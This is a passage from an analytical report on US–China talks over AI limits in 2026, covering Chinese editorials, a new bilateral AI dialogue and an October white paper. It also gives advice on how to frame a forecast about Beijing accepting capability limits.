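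The September editorials suggest that China will reject a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls or aims to preserve an American lead. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says the underlying reason is that Beijing has spent years closing the gap and sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But the editorials were no guide to whether China would talk at all. Less than two weeks after the "fearmongering" remark, China and the United States agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same day, the Chinese foreign ministry politely said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term for AI, as CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

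The October white paper adds nothing on limits, and its principles only repeat Xi's. But it could help someone predict which projects China will offer to developing countries.

A forecast about the talks should specify a limit and a date. For example, a reader could ask whether the Chinese government will publish, by 31 December 2027, its own text accepting a limit on the capabilities or training of AI models. None of the four signals gives much reason to expect that it will. A Chinese rule requiring companies to test powerful models before using them internally would be much stronger evidence, because it would burden Chinese developers whatever the Americans did. The forecast should depend on a Chinese text because the two governments can describe the same meeting differently. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's own record of the meeting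 is short and adds little detail.
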